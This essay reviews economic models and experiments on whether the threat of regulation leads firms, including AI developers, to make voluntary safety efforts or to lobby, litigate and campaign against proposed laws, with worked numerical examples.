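# When the Threat of Regulation Produces Political Resistance Instead of Voluntary Safety Effort

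## What a regulatory threat is meant to do, and what firms can do instead

A regulatory threat is a law or rule that lawmakers have proposed or plausibly will propose, but that is not yet in force. Its strength depends on how likely the rule is and how much it would cost the firm. Campaigners and officials often count on such threats to change what companies do before any vote, and a good deal of economic theory supports that expectation. But a company that sees a costly law coming can also try to stop it, and while doing so may become a worse place for employees who want more safety work. How companies respond matters for artificial intelligence because several US states have passed AI laws, Congress is still arguing over federal ones, and much of the industry's safety practice rests on policies companies wrote themselves.

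### The standard argument

Voluntary safety effort, also called self-regulation, means costly steps that a firm or industry takes to reduce harm beyond what the law requires. A firm that expects a law can take some of these steps early. If they go far enough, the law's supporters may decide that the remaining gains aren't worth a long political fight, and the law never passes or passes in a milder form. Herbert Phillips, technical director of an American trade association for appliance makers, said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote him in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* and develop the idea into an economic model, whose main prediction is that a greater threat of regulation leads firms to cut pollution voluntarily. More recently, the vaping company JUUL restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity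 flavours, which Malhotra (2019) interprets as an attempt to prevent a ban on all flavoured products or on shop sales altogether.

By this reasoning, a firm has a motive to do just enough to stop the law. In a theoretical study, *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) find that the information firms volunteer under threat is mostly just sufficient to deter regulation. They add that self-regulation may fail because of free-riding, since every firm in an industry benefits when the law is prevented, including firms that did nothing to prevent it.

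Economists usually call voluntary effort that makes a law less likely "preempting" regulation, as in Lyon and Maxwell's *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004). American lawyers use "preemption" to mean the overriding of state law by federal law. A firm that preempts regulation in the economists' sense improves its own conduct, while a firm that seeks preemption in the lawyers' sense asks Congress to cancel a state's rule. "Forestalling" is the better word for the voluntary effort because it avoids confusion between the two.

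The threat of regulation is also meant to work inside the company, by helping internal safety advocates, the employees or teams who argue within a firm for more safety effort or for accepting regulation. Advocates compete for budget, and a looming law gives them an argument that a finance director can follow, which is that the company can act now on its own terms or later on the legislature's. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on interviews conducted in 2023 with 16 practitioners from 13 companies. Regulatory pressure and outside cues such as bad press were among the motives they most often named as powerful. This is decent evidence that advocates use the argument and believe it works. It is weaker evidence that the argument works on balance, because the interviewers set out to learn from past successes and so had little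 chance of hearing about threats that backfired. The interviews also concerned fairness and algorithmic bias rather than catastrophic accidents.

People in the same organization may view a law differently depending on their jobs. Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, studied trucking, a Canadian factory and university laboratories. At one university, the environmental, health and safety staff came to treat lawyers from the federal Environmental Protection Agency as allies, and met them more often than a legal settlement required. Laboratory technicians at the bottom of the hierarchy saw regulators as a threat. These regulators were enforcing existing rules, but the finding makes it plausible that a proposed law would also divide a company by job, with the safety staff more inclined than their colleagues to welcome it.

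### How a firm can fight a rule

Political resistance is spending and action meant to stop, weaken, delay or override a rule. To see where a firm can apply it, it helps to follow a US state bill. The bill must pass the state legislature and then goes to the governor, who may sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, but in most states they need two-thirds of the votes, so one official can end a bill that clear majorities supported. A signed law can still fall in court, and Congress can override it by passing a federal law on the same subject. Resistance takes four main forms:

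- Lobbying is the direct persuasion of legislators, governors and agency officials. A developer's staff might ask a committee to strike an audit duty from a bill, or ask the governor for a veto.
- Litigation asks a court to strike down, narrow or delay a rule, as when a trade association sues shortly before a law takes effect. The firm need not always file: an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, *Harnessing Industry Influence*, counts the mere threat of judicial review among the means by which industries pull regulation their way.
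- Election spending tries to change who writes the laws. Its main vehicle is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A super PAC funded by an industry might buy advertisements against the sponsor of a bill.
- A preemption campaign seeks a federal law that overrides state laws. Major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for a federal standard of this kind by May 2026, according to policy analysts in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

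Under floor preemption, a federal minimum overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing. Other forms of preemption also override some or all of the stricter laws. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quotes the law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat, who thought a federal law like the one the White House proposed could override parts of Texas's AI code and leave other parts in place. Preemption can also come with new federal requirements. A bipartisan draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems, but would also require the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Whether a firm that campaigns for preemption wants less regulation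 therefore depends on which federal law it wants.

The same caution applies to resistance in general, because the definition covers good objections as well as bad ones. A frontier bill, meaning one that puts safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models, may define those models so loosely that it covers harmless ones, or require a test that nobody yet knows how to run. A company can object to either flaw in good faith. It can also sincerely prefer one national rule to the "patchwork" of state rules that industry groups and free-market think tanks complain about. A firm that objects to the drafting can offer replacement text that keeps the duty, and should drop its opposition once the sponsor accepts the text. It has no reason to stop doing voluntarily what the bill would have required. If the firm raises a new objection after each amendment, the drafting was probably not the problem.

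Some firms lobby for stricter rules. Lyon and Maxwell note that businesses do not always want to forestall regulation and may have other aims, such as raising rivals' costs. A large developer that already runs the tests a bill would require loses little if the bill passes, while a smaller competitor may lose a lot. Whether a firm supports or opposes regulation is therefore weak evidence of how much it cares about safety.

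### Three claims that people run together

The view that regulatory threats backfire contains at least three separate claims, and evidence for one of them can be evidence against another.

The substitution claim is that resistance replaces safety effort. Two activities are substitutes if making one cheaper or more useful leads a firm to do less of the other. If the firm can defeat a bill for less than it would cost to satisfy the bill's supporters, it has no need to satisfy them. Baron (2014), in *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, reaches this result in a formal model and also finds the reverse effect. When activists make an issue more salient to voters, lobbying becomes more expensive, so the firm lobbies less and regulates itself more. The claim would gain support if a firm's lobbying rose and its safety spending fell as a bill gained ground, compared with similar firms outside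 the bill's reach. It would gain more if safety spending recovered once lobbying became harder. Evidence that both rose would count against the claim. Flat safety spending alongside a sharp rise in lobbying would also count against it, provided safety spending at comparable firms was flat too, since a rich company can pay for a political campaign without cutting its safety budget.

The complements claim is that resistance and safety effort rise together. Activities are complements if making one cheaper or more useful leads the firm to do more of the other. A lobbyist can cite a voluntary programme when arguing against regulation, and officials may be readier to listen to a company with a good reputation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies asking for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation, which would make the safety effort part of the lobbying.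 Evidence for the claim would include the same firms increasing both at about the same time, and lobbyists citing the programme as a reason to drop the bill. If firms that expand their programmes cut their lobbying, the claim is wrong. A correlation across firms is weak evidence, because large companies tend to do more of both.

The complements claim also requires real effort to rise, but published effort is easier to count. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins and Saeri (2025) analysed OpenAI's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities and concluded that it lets the chief executive deploy systems above the level at which the policy encourages deployment. Gray and Silbey found that factory managers had safety guards fitted and oil spills cleaned up for the day of an outside visit, and that the guards were off again a day later. By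 contrast, Wang and colleagues heard of a company that did responsible-AI work but kept quiet about it for fear of bad press. Counting announcements can therefore overstate or understate real effort. Staff numbers, budgets, computing power set aside for safety research and delayed product launches are better measures, though outsiders rarely see them.

The closing-ranks claim is that a strong threat of regulation weakens safety advocates inside firms, because a firm or industry that unites against an outside threat tolerates less dissent. During a fight over a bill, the other side could quote an engineer who says the product is dangerous. Evidence for the claim would be that, as a bill advances, advocates lose staff, access to management or their jobs at a higher rate than in comparable firms with no bill to fear. The strongest evidence would be records in which managers give the political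 fight as the reason. If advocates gained budget or seniority under threat, that would count against the claim, and if they suffered the same losses in firms with no bill to fear, the bill was not the cause. The claim can hold even where total safety spending rises, for example if the new money goes to lawyers and public-relations staff who answer to the people running the campaign against the bill.

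One historical case suggests that the answer may be mixed. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) traced how a movement against genetic engineering affected six German pharmaceutical firms in the 1980s, before a federal law on the technology took effect. The pressure came from protests, hostile media and blocked building permits as much as from the prospect of legislation. It divided company elites and weakened the internal champions of biotechnology. Yet public-relations departments organised a counter-offensive, and neither corporate leaders nor scientists took up the activists' cause. The case shows that a firm can fight back in public while its leaders lose confidence in private, so an aggressive public campaign doesn't prove that critics inside the firm have lost.

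### The missing counterfactual

All three claims compare what a firm did under threat with what it would have done without the threat, which nobody observes. Simpler comparisons mislead because they leave other explanations open. If safety effort is low where bills are pending, the bills may have reduced it, or legislators may have written the bills because effort was already low. If effort falls after a bill appears, a new competitor or a bad financial year could equally explain the fall.

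Formal models avoid the difficulty by assumption. The modeller raises the threat, holds everything else fixed and works out what a profit-seeking firm would do. This can show that an argument is logically consistent, and sometimes that a popular one isn't. Lyon and Maxwell find that making a law more likely can raise or lower voluntary effort, contrary to the usual advice that a strong and credible threat gets results. Models can't show how common either case is.

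Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, randomly assigned voters, activists and government officials to see different voluntary environmental programmes, then measured how much each group still wanted strict regulation. Relatively modest programmes reduced the demand in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the programmes caused the change, and it shows that companies could benefit from using self-regulation to forestall stricter rules. The experiments didn't test whether managers under threat would choose self-regulation over lobbying, and researchers can't easily do so by assigning real bills to real companies at random.

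With firm-level and regional data, researchers can compare firms that face a strong threat of regulation with firms that face a weaker one. Maxwell and colleagues studied US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. They used conservation-group membership per head as a proxy for the threat in each state. Since heavy pollution may drive people to join such groups, they predicted membership from other features of the state and used only the predicted part. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases. This method removes the bias only if those features don't affect pollution in some other way. Companies also had to disclose their releases publicly from 1987. The economists suggest that disclosure raised the threat of regulation, but embarrassment in front of customers and neighbours could have produced much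 the same fall. The regression also explains only pollution, so it doesn't show whether the same firms were spending more on lobbyists.

Company memos may record which options managers considered, what they expected to happen if they did nothing, and why they chose as they did. Researchers then have at least the managers' own view of the counterfactual. But internal files mostly become public through lawsuits, and companies taken to court over hidden dangers are not a representative sample of companies threatened with regulation.

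The record of AI developers from 2024 to 2026 covers the firms in question, but it is short, includes only a handful of companies and has no clean comparison group, since the bills arrived in the middle of a commercial race. Commercial pressure was already evident in some of the interviews that Wang and colleagues held in 2023. Many participants said that generative AI had made people at their companies more aware of the technology's harms, but in many cases the excitement to build and deploy it outweighed the concern. One said that interest in responsible AI had grown but had not gained power on balance, because the business side had gained more momentum. If a safety team at an AI company later lost influence, competition could have been the cause even without a bill.

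## Formal models of the choice between voluntary effort and lobbying

Economists who model regulatory threats usually describe a polluting industry and a group that wants less pollution. Abatement, the amount of pollution a firm prevents, can stand for any costly reduction in harm. Each player chooses its best option given what the others will do. Economists use these models to work out when voluntary effort costs a firm less than a political fight, though small changes in the assumptions often reverse the answer.

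### Threats that work, up to a point

Maxwell and colleagues built a game with three stages. Firms first make a binding choice of how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise, which costs them a fixed sum because they have to learn what the pollution does to them, find one another and agree on a strategy. If they organise, consumers and firms both spend money on lobbying, and that spending determines how much more pollution the law requires firms to cut. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

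Firms can deter consumers from lobbying for a law by voluntarily cutting pollution. Suppose organising and lobbying would cost consumers 30. They will lobby only if the law would add protection worth more than 30 to them, so firms need to cut pollution just enough that the law would add less than that. The firms then save their own lobbying costs. Consumers are also better off than if they had lobbied against firms that had done nothing, provided that neither side's lobbying much changes the effectiveness of the other's.

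In this model, the threat of regulation grows as organising gets cheaper for consumers. When organising is very expensive, firms can ignore consumers and do nothing. As the cost falls, firms have to do more to keep consumers out of politics. But if organising becomes too cheap, satisfying consumers may cost firms more than fighting them, in which case voluntary effort drops to zero. If lobbying is expensive enough for consumers, however, effort continues even when organising is free. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that a government that pays for consumer advocates could lose voluntary effort and get a costly political contest instead.

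Lyon and Maxwell found a similar gap in their 2004 model when they varied the chance that a bill passes. Their industry pays z² to abate an amount z, a campaign group values that abatement at z, and the proposed law would require abatement of ½. The group must spend k to get the law proposed, after which it passes with probability ρ. If the industry has already abated V, the group can expect to gain ρ(½ − V) by campaigning, and it stays out when that is no more than k. To stop the campaign, the industry therefore needs to abate

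V = ½ − k/ρ

at a cost of V². If it does nothing, its expected cost is ρ/4.

When k = 0.05, a bill with a 15% chance of passing requires voluntary abatement of only 0.17. That costs 0.028, less than the 0.038 the industry would expect to lose by doing nothing, so it makes the effort. At 50%, it would have to abate 0.40 at a cost of 0.16, so it does nothing and accepts an expected loss of 0.125. At 90%, the required abatement is only slightly higher, at 0.44, but the expected loss from doing nothing has risen to 0.225, so the industry makes the effort again. For this value of k, the industry does nothing when the bill's chance of passing is between about 17% and 75%.

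A bill with an even chance of passing can thus produce less voluntary effort than one that is unlikely to pass. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue might go through the same stages over time, with an early burst of voluntary action, a quiet period, and a second burst as a law becomes likely. The gap narrows as campaigning becomes more expensive for the group, and with these formulas it disappears when k exceeds about 0.074.

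Uncertainty about the group's campaign costs can also raise or lower the industry's effort. In one of their simulations, the bill has a 90% chance of passing and the group's expected cost is 0.17. An industry that is nearly sure of this cost sets abatement at 0.32. If the cost is equally likely to be somewhat lower or higher, the industry raises abatement to 0.37 in case the group can campaign cheaply. With an expected cost of 0.05, the same uncertainty lowers abatement from 0.45 to 0.39. Preventing the cheapest campaign would then take as much abatement as the law would require, so the industry stops trying to deter a group with low or average costs.

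### How effort weakens the push for a law

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, voluntary effort that fails to stop the campaign for a bill is wasted, because it doesn't change the bill's chances of passing. In Fleckinger and Glachant's *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (2010), voluntary effort has a more gradual effect, making officials less keen to push for a law.

The firm moves first and abates an amount r, at a cost C(r) that rises faster and faster. A regulator, who wants to maximise social welfare U, can then ask the legislature to require the best level of abatement, q∗. Passage is uncertain, but the regulator can improve the odds by gathering evidence and answering objections. Getting the law through with probability p costs the regulator γ(p), which also rises at an increasing rate. If the bill fails, abatement stays at r. The regulator therefore chooses p to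 make

pU(q∗) + (1 − p)U(r) − γ(p)

as large as possible, and the best choice satisfies

γ′(p) = U(q∗) − U(r).

The left side is the cost of making the law slightly more likely, and the right side is the improvement the law would bring over what the firm already does. A larger r shrinks that improvement, so the regulator puts in less work and p falls.

The firm weighs the lower chance of legislation against the cost of abating an amount r, which it bears even if no law would have passed. Fleckinger and Glachant show that when legislation is the regulator's only tool, the firm always makes some effort, because the first units of abatement cost almost nothing and reduce the chance of the expensive law.

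In a constructed example, let abatement q cost the firm q²/2 and bring society a benefit of q, so that welfare is q − q²/2 and the best level of abatement is 1. Suppose a law would require that level, and the regulator must spend p²/2 to give it a probability p of passing. If the firm does nothing, the law has a 50% chance of passing and the firm's expected cost is 0.25. The firm minimizes its expected cost by voluntarily abating about 0.36, which lowers the law's chance to about 21% and the firm's expected cost to 0.15. Expected welfare, net of the regulator's costs, rises from 0.125 to 0.31. The public gains even though the law is less likely to pass, because some abatement is now certain and the regulator could still have pushed as hard as before.

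The result changes if the regulator can negotiate an agreement with the firm before turning to the legislature. Both sides then prefer a deal, because it gives them certainty and saves the regulator the cost of the legislative push. The terms depend on what each would get if the talks failed. Voluntary effort made beforehand makes the law less likely, so the firm can refuse a demanding agreement at less risk. A firm that looks ahead will make the effort only if it leads to a laxer agreement, and welfare falls whenever it makes that effort.

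In the example, suppose the regulator has enough bargaining power to hold the firm to the cost it would expect from legislation. Without earlier effort, that cost is 0.25, the two sides agree on abatement of 0.71, and welfare is 0.46. If the firm first abates 0.36 voluntarily, the expected cost falls to 0.15, the agreed abatement to 0.55, and welfare to 0.40.

When the regulator is a weak negotiator, the firm can get most of what it wants in the talks, so it makes no voluntary effort beforehand. If the regulator has no bargaining power at all, welfare in the example is 0.125 with negotiation, against 0.31 if the regulator could only legislate. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that banning such agreements would help the public where regulators are weak and hurt it where they are strong. A voluntary agreement also needs a credible threat of legislation behind it. In the single-firm model of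 *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, but the abatement it delivers depends on how likely legislation is.

In Lyon and Maxwell's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), the government turns to a voluntary programme only after its bill has failed, and it attracts firms with subsidies. Fleckinger and Glachant note that self-regulation raises welfare under that arrangement, the opposite of their own result. Whether a company's early safety measures help the public can therefore depend on whether officials negotiate before or after the legislature votes.

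### What changes when the firm can lobby

Baron gives the firm a second way to avoid a law, lobbying, and treats the legislature as a body that often can't act. Each issue has a range of policies, called the gridlock interval, that the legislature can't change because at least one legislator whose agreement it needs would object. A firm whose current conduct falls outside this range can expect a law. If the firm regulates itself just enough to reach the edge of the range, the legislature can't agree to require more.

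Baron finds that lobbying and self-regulation are substitutes, because lobbying reduces how much self-regulation a firm needs to forestall regulation. When the issue is salient, legislators are more expensive to win over because their constituents are watching, so the firm shifts back towards self-regulation.

Fleckinger and Glachant also add lobbying to their model. The regulator spends γ to promote the law and the firm spends β against it, and the law passes with probability γ/(γ + β). Write ΔU for the welfare the law would add and ΔC for the cost it would add to the firm, both measured from the firm's current effort. When each side spends the amount that is best for it,

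p = ΔU / (ΔU + ΔC).

Voluntary effort still lowers the chance of the law, so their earlier results largely carry over.

Their appendix also has the firm's lobbying fall as its voluntary effort rises, which would agree with Baron. This step contains a slip in the 2010 working paper, where the formula for the firm's spending is in fact the one for the regulator's. Solving the same equations for the firm gives

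β = ΔU(ΔC)² / (ΔU + ΔC)².

The firm's lobbying spending falls as voluntary effort rises if the firm has at least as much at stake as the regulator. If the regulator has more at stake, the firm's spending can rise at first. Suppose the law is worth 4 to the regulator and would cost the firm 1. The firm then spends 0.16 on lobbying and is unlikely to win. If voluntary effort cuts the two stakes to 2 and 0.9, the regulator fights less hard, the firm's chances improve, and its spending rises to 0.19. The correction doesn't overturn the finding that the firm makes some voluntary effort, because the first units of effort still lower its total expected cost. But the model now supports the claim that voluntary effort replaces lobbying only under some conditions.

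Harsher proposals also tend to provoke more resistance. Lyon and Maxwell's 2000 model, following earlier work by Lewis, assumes that a pollution tax is less likely to pass the more the industry would lose from it. The probability of regulation is therefore hard to separate from its cost to the industry. If a bill that would cost an industry 100 has a 40% chance of passing and a version that would cost 200 has a 15% chance, the harsher bill is the weaker threat, with an expected cost of 30 instead of 40.

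Lyon and Maxwell illustrate the point with the energy tax that President Clinton proposed in 1993. According to a newspaper account they quote, lobbyists began planning against it in December 1992, before he took office, and business associations helped organise a coalition of 1,400 lobbies. By June the tax was full of exemptions they had won, and the White House withdrew it. Later that year the administration presented a climate plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes instead.

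Lyon and Maxwell do not think the threat of a tax worked, even though many companies joined those programmes. The officials they interviewed at the Environmental Protection Agency did not describe regulatory threats as important to the creation of such programmes, and a case study of Johnson & Johnson found that it joined several mainly for the free technical help. Lyon and Maxwell take the same view of an earlier programme covering the seventeen toxic chemicals that Maxwell and colleagues had studied. By most accounts, that programme began because large polluters asked for official recognition. Fear of regulation may still have contributed to the fall in releases of those chemicals, but the programme's existence is poor evidence that it did.

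Low spending on lobbying can be a similarly misleading measure of resistance. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) models an agency that writes rules under powers delegated by Congress, while the industry lobbies to soften those rules. Regulation is strongest when lobbying is costly, the agency is tough and Congress sets a high baseline. If lobbying is cheap for the industry and a heavy burden for the agency, the prospect of it can lead the agency to choose the policy the industry prefers, with hardly any lobbying taking place.

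In most of these models a law either passes as proposed or fails, but real lobbyists often try to weaken a bill. Fleckinger and Glachant consider a variant in which some law is certain to pass and the regulator can influence only how strict it is. If the firm and the regulator cannot negotiate an agreement, the firm makes just enough voluntary effort to get the regulator to drop the law, and society is exactly as well off as under the law. If they can negotiate, the firm makes no effort beforehand.

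A weakened law can also be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the rules demand less safety than the companies would have reached without them, the first company may switch to doing only the minimum required. The paper is about rules in force, so it doesn't show how companies respond to a threat. But if its result holds, lobbying that turns a strong bill into a weak one could do more damage than lobbying that defeats it.

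### A worked example

This constructed example uses numbers chosen only to show how the choice works. A firm faces a law that would cost it K and has a 50% chance of passing. It has three options. If it does nothing, its expected cost is 0.5K. A voluntary programme costs 0.4K and cuts the law's chance of passing to 10%. The programme counts towards compliance, so the firm would owe only the remaining 0.6K if the law passed anyway. A lobbying campaign costs a flat 15 and cuts the chance of passing to 20%.

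| Response | Expected cost | K = 30 | K = 100 | K = 100, campaign costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5K | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Voluntary effort | 0.4K + 0.1 × 0.6K = 0.46K | 13.8 | 46 | 46 |
| Lobbying | campaign cost + 0.2K | 21 | 35 | 60 |

Voluntary effort is the cheapest option at K = 30, but lobbying is cheapest at K = 100, with the switch near K = 58. The cost of voluntary effort rises with the cost of the law, while the price of the campaign stays the same, so a more expensive law favors lobbying. If public attention raises the price of the campaign to 40, voluntary effort is again cheapest at K = 100. Attention could have the same effect by making lobbying less successful. If the campaign still cost 15 but reduced the chance of the law passing only to 35%, the firm's expected cost would be 50, compared with 46 for voluntary effort.

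Raising K pushes the firm towards lobbying, but a higher chance that the law passes makes effort more attractive. Suppose the law's initial chance rises from 50% to 80%, and that effort and lobbying reduce it in the same proportions as before, to 16% and 32%. The expected cost is then 0.496K for effort and 15 + 0.32K for lobbying, so the firm prefers effort until K reaches about 85. This is because the programme keeps its value if the law passes, while the money spent on a failed campaign is lost. On these assumptions, supporters of a bill who want voluntary action would do better to improve its chances than to make it harsher.

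The firm also has no reason to combine the voluntary programme with lobbying. Without the programme, lobbying at K = 100 cuts the chance of the law passing by 30 percentage points, which saves an expected 30 at a cost of 15. After the programme, the law has only a 10% chance of passing and would cost the firm only 60 more. If lobbying cut that chance in the same proportion, to 4%, it would save an expected 3.6 and still cost 15. The programme and lobbying are substitutes in this example because each makes the other less useful.

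These results depend on lobbying costs not growing with K. If lobbying always cost a fixed share of K, it would be the cheapest option for every law at 15% and for no law at 50%. Flat costs are plausible for a single bill, since a team of lobbyists doesn't cost twice as much when the law is twice as expensive. But opponents may spend more when more is at stake. In Fleckinger and Glachant's contest model, the firm's lobbying doubles if the law's cost to the firm and its value to the regulator both double. If only the firm's cost rises, its lobbying levels off and the law becomes less likely to pass. A switch from effort to lobbying is therefore easiest to explain for laws whose costs grow faster than their benefits.

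The difference between making the effort and doing nothing is also small. If the initial chance of a law were 45%, the firm at K = 30 would expect to lose 13.5 by doing nothing and 13.8 by making the effort, so it would do nothing. The extent to which effort reduces the demand for a law can't be determined from theory, but Malhotra and colleagues measured it in experiments.

### When the two rise together

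A firm does more of both if voluntary effort makes lobbying more effective, as when its lobbyists can point to a programme. In another constructed case, K = 100 and the law has a 50% chance of passing, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 50. A small programme costs 10, which counts towards compliance, and reduces the chance only to 45%, for an expected total of 50.5. Lobbying alone costs 15 and reduces the chance to 40%, for a total of 55. Neither is worthwhile alone. If the two together reduce the chance to 10%, the firm will do both, because it pays 25 now and expects to pay another 9 later, for a total of 34. The programme is then valuable to the firm mainly because it supports the lobbying. Researchers can use firm-level data to test whether voluntary effort and lobbying rise together in practice.

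Maxwell and colleagues found another way that effort and lobbying can rise together, in cases where voluntary effort fails to keep consumers out of politics. Abatement becomes more expensive the further it goes, so firms that have already done some have more to lose from each additional requirement and lobby harder against it. Consumers already have part of what they wanted, so they lobby less. The law then requires less than it otherwise would have, but this reduction is smaller than the firms' voluntary abatement, so total abatement rises.

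Fleckinger and Glachant's model differs from Maxwell and colleagues' mostly because it describes a different kind of law. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the law sets a total level of effort and counts what the firm has already done, so early effort reduces what the firm could still lose. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the law requires effort on top of what the firm has done voluntarily. A bill that requires every developer to reach a stated standard is closer to the first kind, while one that requires firms to improve on their current practice is closer to the second and gives them more reason to fight after they have made an effort.

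### Reasons to hold back

If a political fight happens anyway, the firms in Maxwell and colleagues' model would have been better off without the voluntary effort, since they end up with more abatement and higher lobbying costs. A firm that doubts its effort will prevent the law may therefore make none. It may also worry that its effort will reveal abatement costs to regulators. Models of this kind usually assume that regulators already know these costs. If they are unsure, a firm that shows a safety measure is affordable gives them a reason to require it, and perhaps to require more. A firm that expects this might hide how cheap a measure is or delay trying it.

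Free-riding by rivals can also deter a firm from voluntary effort. Suppose that in the worked example a single firm's programme lowers the chance of the law passing only to 30%, because the rest of the industry does nothing. The expected cost of voluntary effort is then 0.58K, compared with 0.5K for doing nothing. Fleckinger and Glachant find that, without negotiated agreements, each firm does less when the industry is larger. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms can forestall a law in more circumstances if they coordinate, and therefore favour letting industries agree on common pollution limits.

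Some firms may still make a voluntary effort when others don't. Suijs and Wielhouwer model two firms that compete for an investor's money and face a possible law on disclosure. When regulation is cheap to impose, the two often can't prevent it by disclosing equal amounts, but they can if one discloses more than the other. But one firm is then better off than the other, so each may wait for its rival to take the worse position. Suijs and Wielhouwer conclude that authorities don't always need a whole industry to sign up, and that a few firms, preferably the market leaders, may be enough.

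Negotiated agreements can give the least willing firm more influence than the others. Fleckinger and Glachant model an agreement that fails unless every firm joins, and in which the regulator has all the bargaining power. One firm then does less than the others beforehand, and the regulator has to set terms that this firm will accept. The other firms voluntarily do as much as the agreement will require, because doing so makes legislation less likely and the agreement milder.

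Firms can free-ride on lobbying too, but the problem may be easier to solve there. A trade association can collect dues and hire one team of lobbyists for all its members, whereas voluntary effort requires each firm to change its own products or factories. Industries can also coordinate on voluntary standards, but someone then has to check that members comply. These differences could lead an industry to lobby even where joint voluntary effort would be cheaper for its members as a group.

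### Boycotts as a second source of pressure

A firm threatened with a law often also faces pressure from customers and activists. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2013) modelled a firm, an activist group and a regulator who can each act at any moment. The activists can start a boycott, which hurts the firm but also takes money and effort from the activists. The boycott continues until the firm regulates itself, the activists give up or the regulator steps in. Egorov and Harstad assume that government regulation costs the firm more than self-regulation does.

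When there is no regulator, the firm regulates itself to avoid or end a boycott, and activists keep boycotts going because boycotts make self-regulation more likely. This description fits Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage facility at sea. Sales at Shell stations in Germany fell by as much as 40%, and the company dropped the plan after two months.

When the model includes a regulator, the firm regulates itself to prevent a law, and activists boycott because the regulator is more likely to act during a boycott. Boycotts also tend to be shorter and fail more often than they do without a regulator. Activists and the regulator are each less likely to act when the other might, so pressure from one partly replaces pressure from the other. A government that becomes more active may therefore get less help from activists than it expected.

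The regulator in this game holds off because the firm might still act on its own. The journal version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that this possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. A firm can prolong the delay with small concessions. Nestlé made some during the long boycotts over its marketing of infant formula, then went back on them, and India effectively banned the company's promotion of breastmilk substitutes in 2003.

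Baron's model also includes both kinds of pressure. An activist campaign can push a firm to do more than it would need to do to prevent legislation. Public anger can therefore produce voluntary effort even when the firm has nothing to fear from lawmakers, so a firm that improves its conduct while a bill is pending may be responding mostly to its customers.

### The firm as a single mind

These models treat each firm as one decision-maker with one set of aims. Suijs and Wielhouwer come closest to an exception, because the managers in their model want to attract as much investment as they can, which may conflict with the firm's own interest. But each firm still has one manager, who chooses alone. None of the models includes people within a firm who argue for more safety effort, lose their budgets or leave, so the models don't predict whether a regulatory threat strengthens or weakens internal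 safety advocates.

This omission could also change the predictions about the firm. In the worked example at K = 100, lobbying is cheaper than voluntary effort only if it cuts the law's chance of passing below 31%. The modelled firm knows that lobbying will cut it to 20%. A real company has to estimate that figure, and the staff who would run the lobbying campaign may be more optimistic than the staff who would run the safety programme. If managers hear only from the lobbying staff, the company may lobby when voluntary effort would have cost it less.

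## Experiments on support for regulation and on dissent under outside threat

Economists' models of forestalling have to assume how much a voluntary programme weakens demand for a law. Survey experiments can measure part of that effect. Researchers tell some randomly chosen participants what companies are doing voluntarily, tell the others nothing or something neutral, and then ask everyone how strongly they support a stricter rule. Psychologists use similar comparisons to study how groups that feel threatened treat critics, which bears on the claim that groups close ranks under outside threat.

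### How much voluntary measures lower support for a law

Malhotra and colleagues found that describing modest voluntary programmes to voters, activists and government officials weakened demand for strict rules in all three groups. Audubon, a bird-conservation organisation, helped them reach the activists, and their study of officials was also the pilot for a survey panel called CivicPulse. The largest effect came from a case about neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Support for a complete ban fell when participants learned that every company in the industry had taken voluntary steps.

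Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, distinguishes deep voluntary commitments, where each firm does a lot, from broad ones, where many firms take part. Citing Malhotra and colleagues, Kolcava writes that shallow commitments can be enough if they are broad. An industry's cheapest strategy would then be for every firm to promise a little.

Later evidence makes that strategy look less reliable, at least with the general public. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, repeated the neonicotinoid test on a sample designed to resemble the US population and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant result. The full sample is the better guide to what an industry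 could achieve, since many voters won't absorb the message either.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment on the same insecticides that focused on a single company, Walmart. They designed it so that voluntary measures would be as likely as possible to change people's views. They chose an issue on which few people have fixed views, used real marketing material from Walmart and the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave all participants some arguments against regulation so that they would feel free to oppose it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 (one-seventh of a standard deviation) when the researchers compared groups, and by about 5 points when they compared each participant's own answers.

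Two opposite reactions seem to explain why the change was so small. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so supported regulation less. These participants also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought that supported regulation more. A voluntary programme can make a law look both unnecessary and achievable, so its net effect on opinion may be positive, negative or close to zero.

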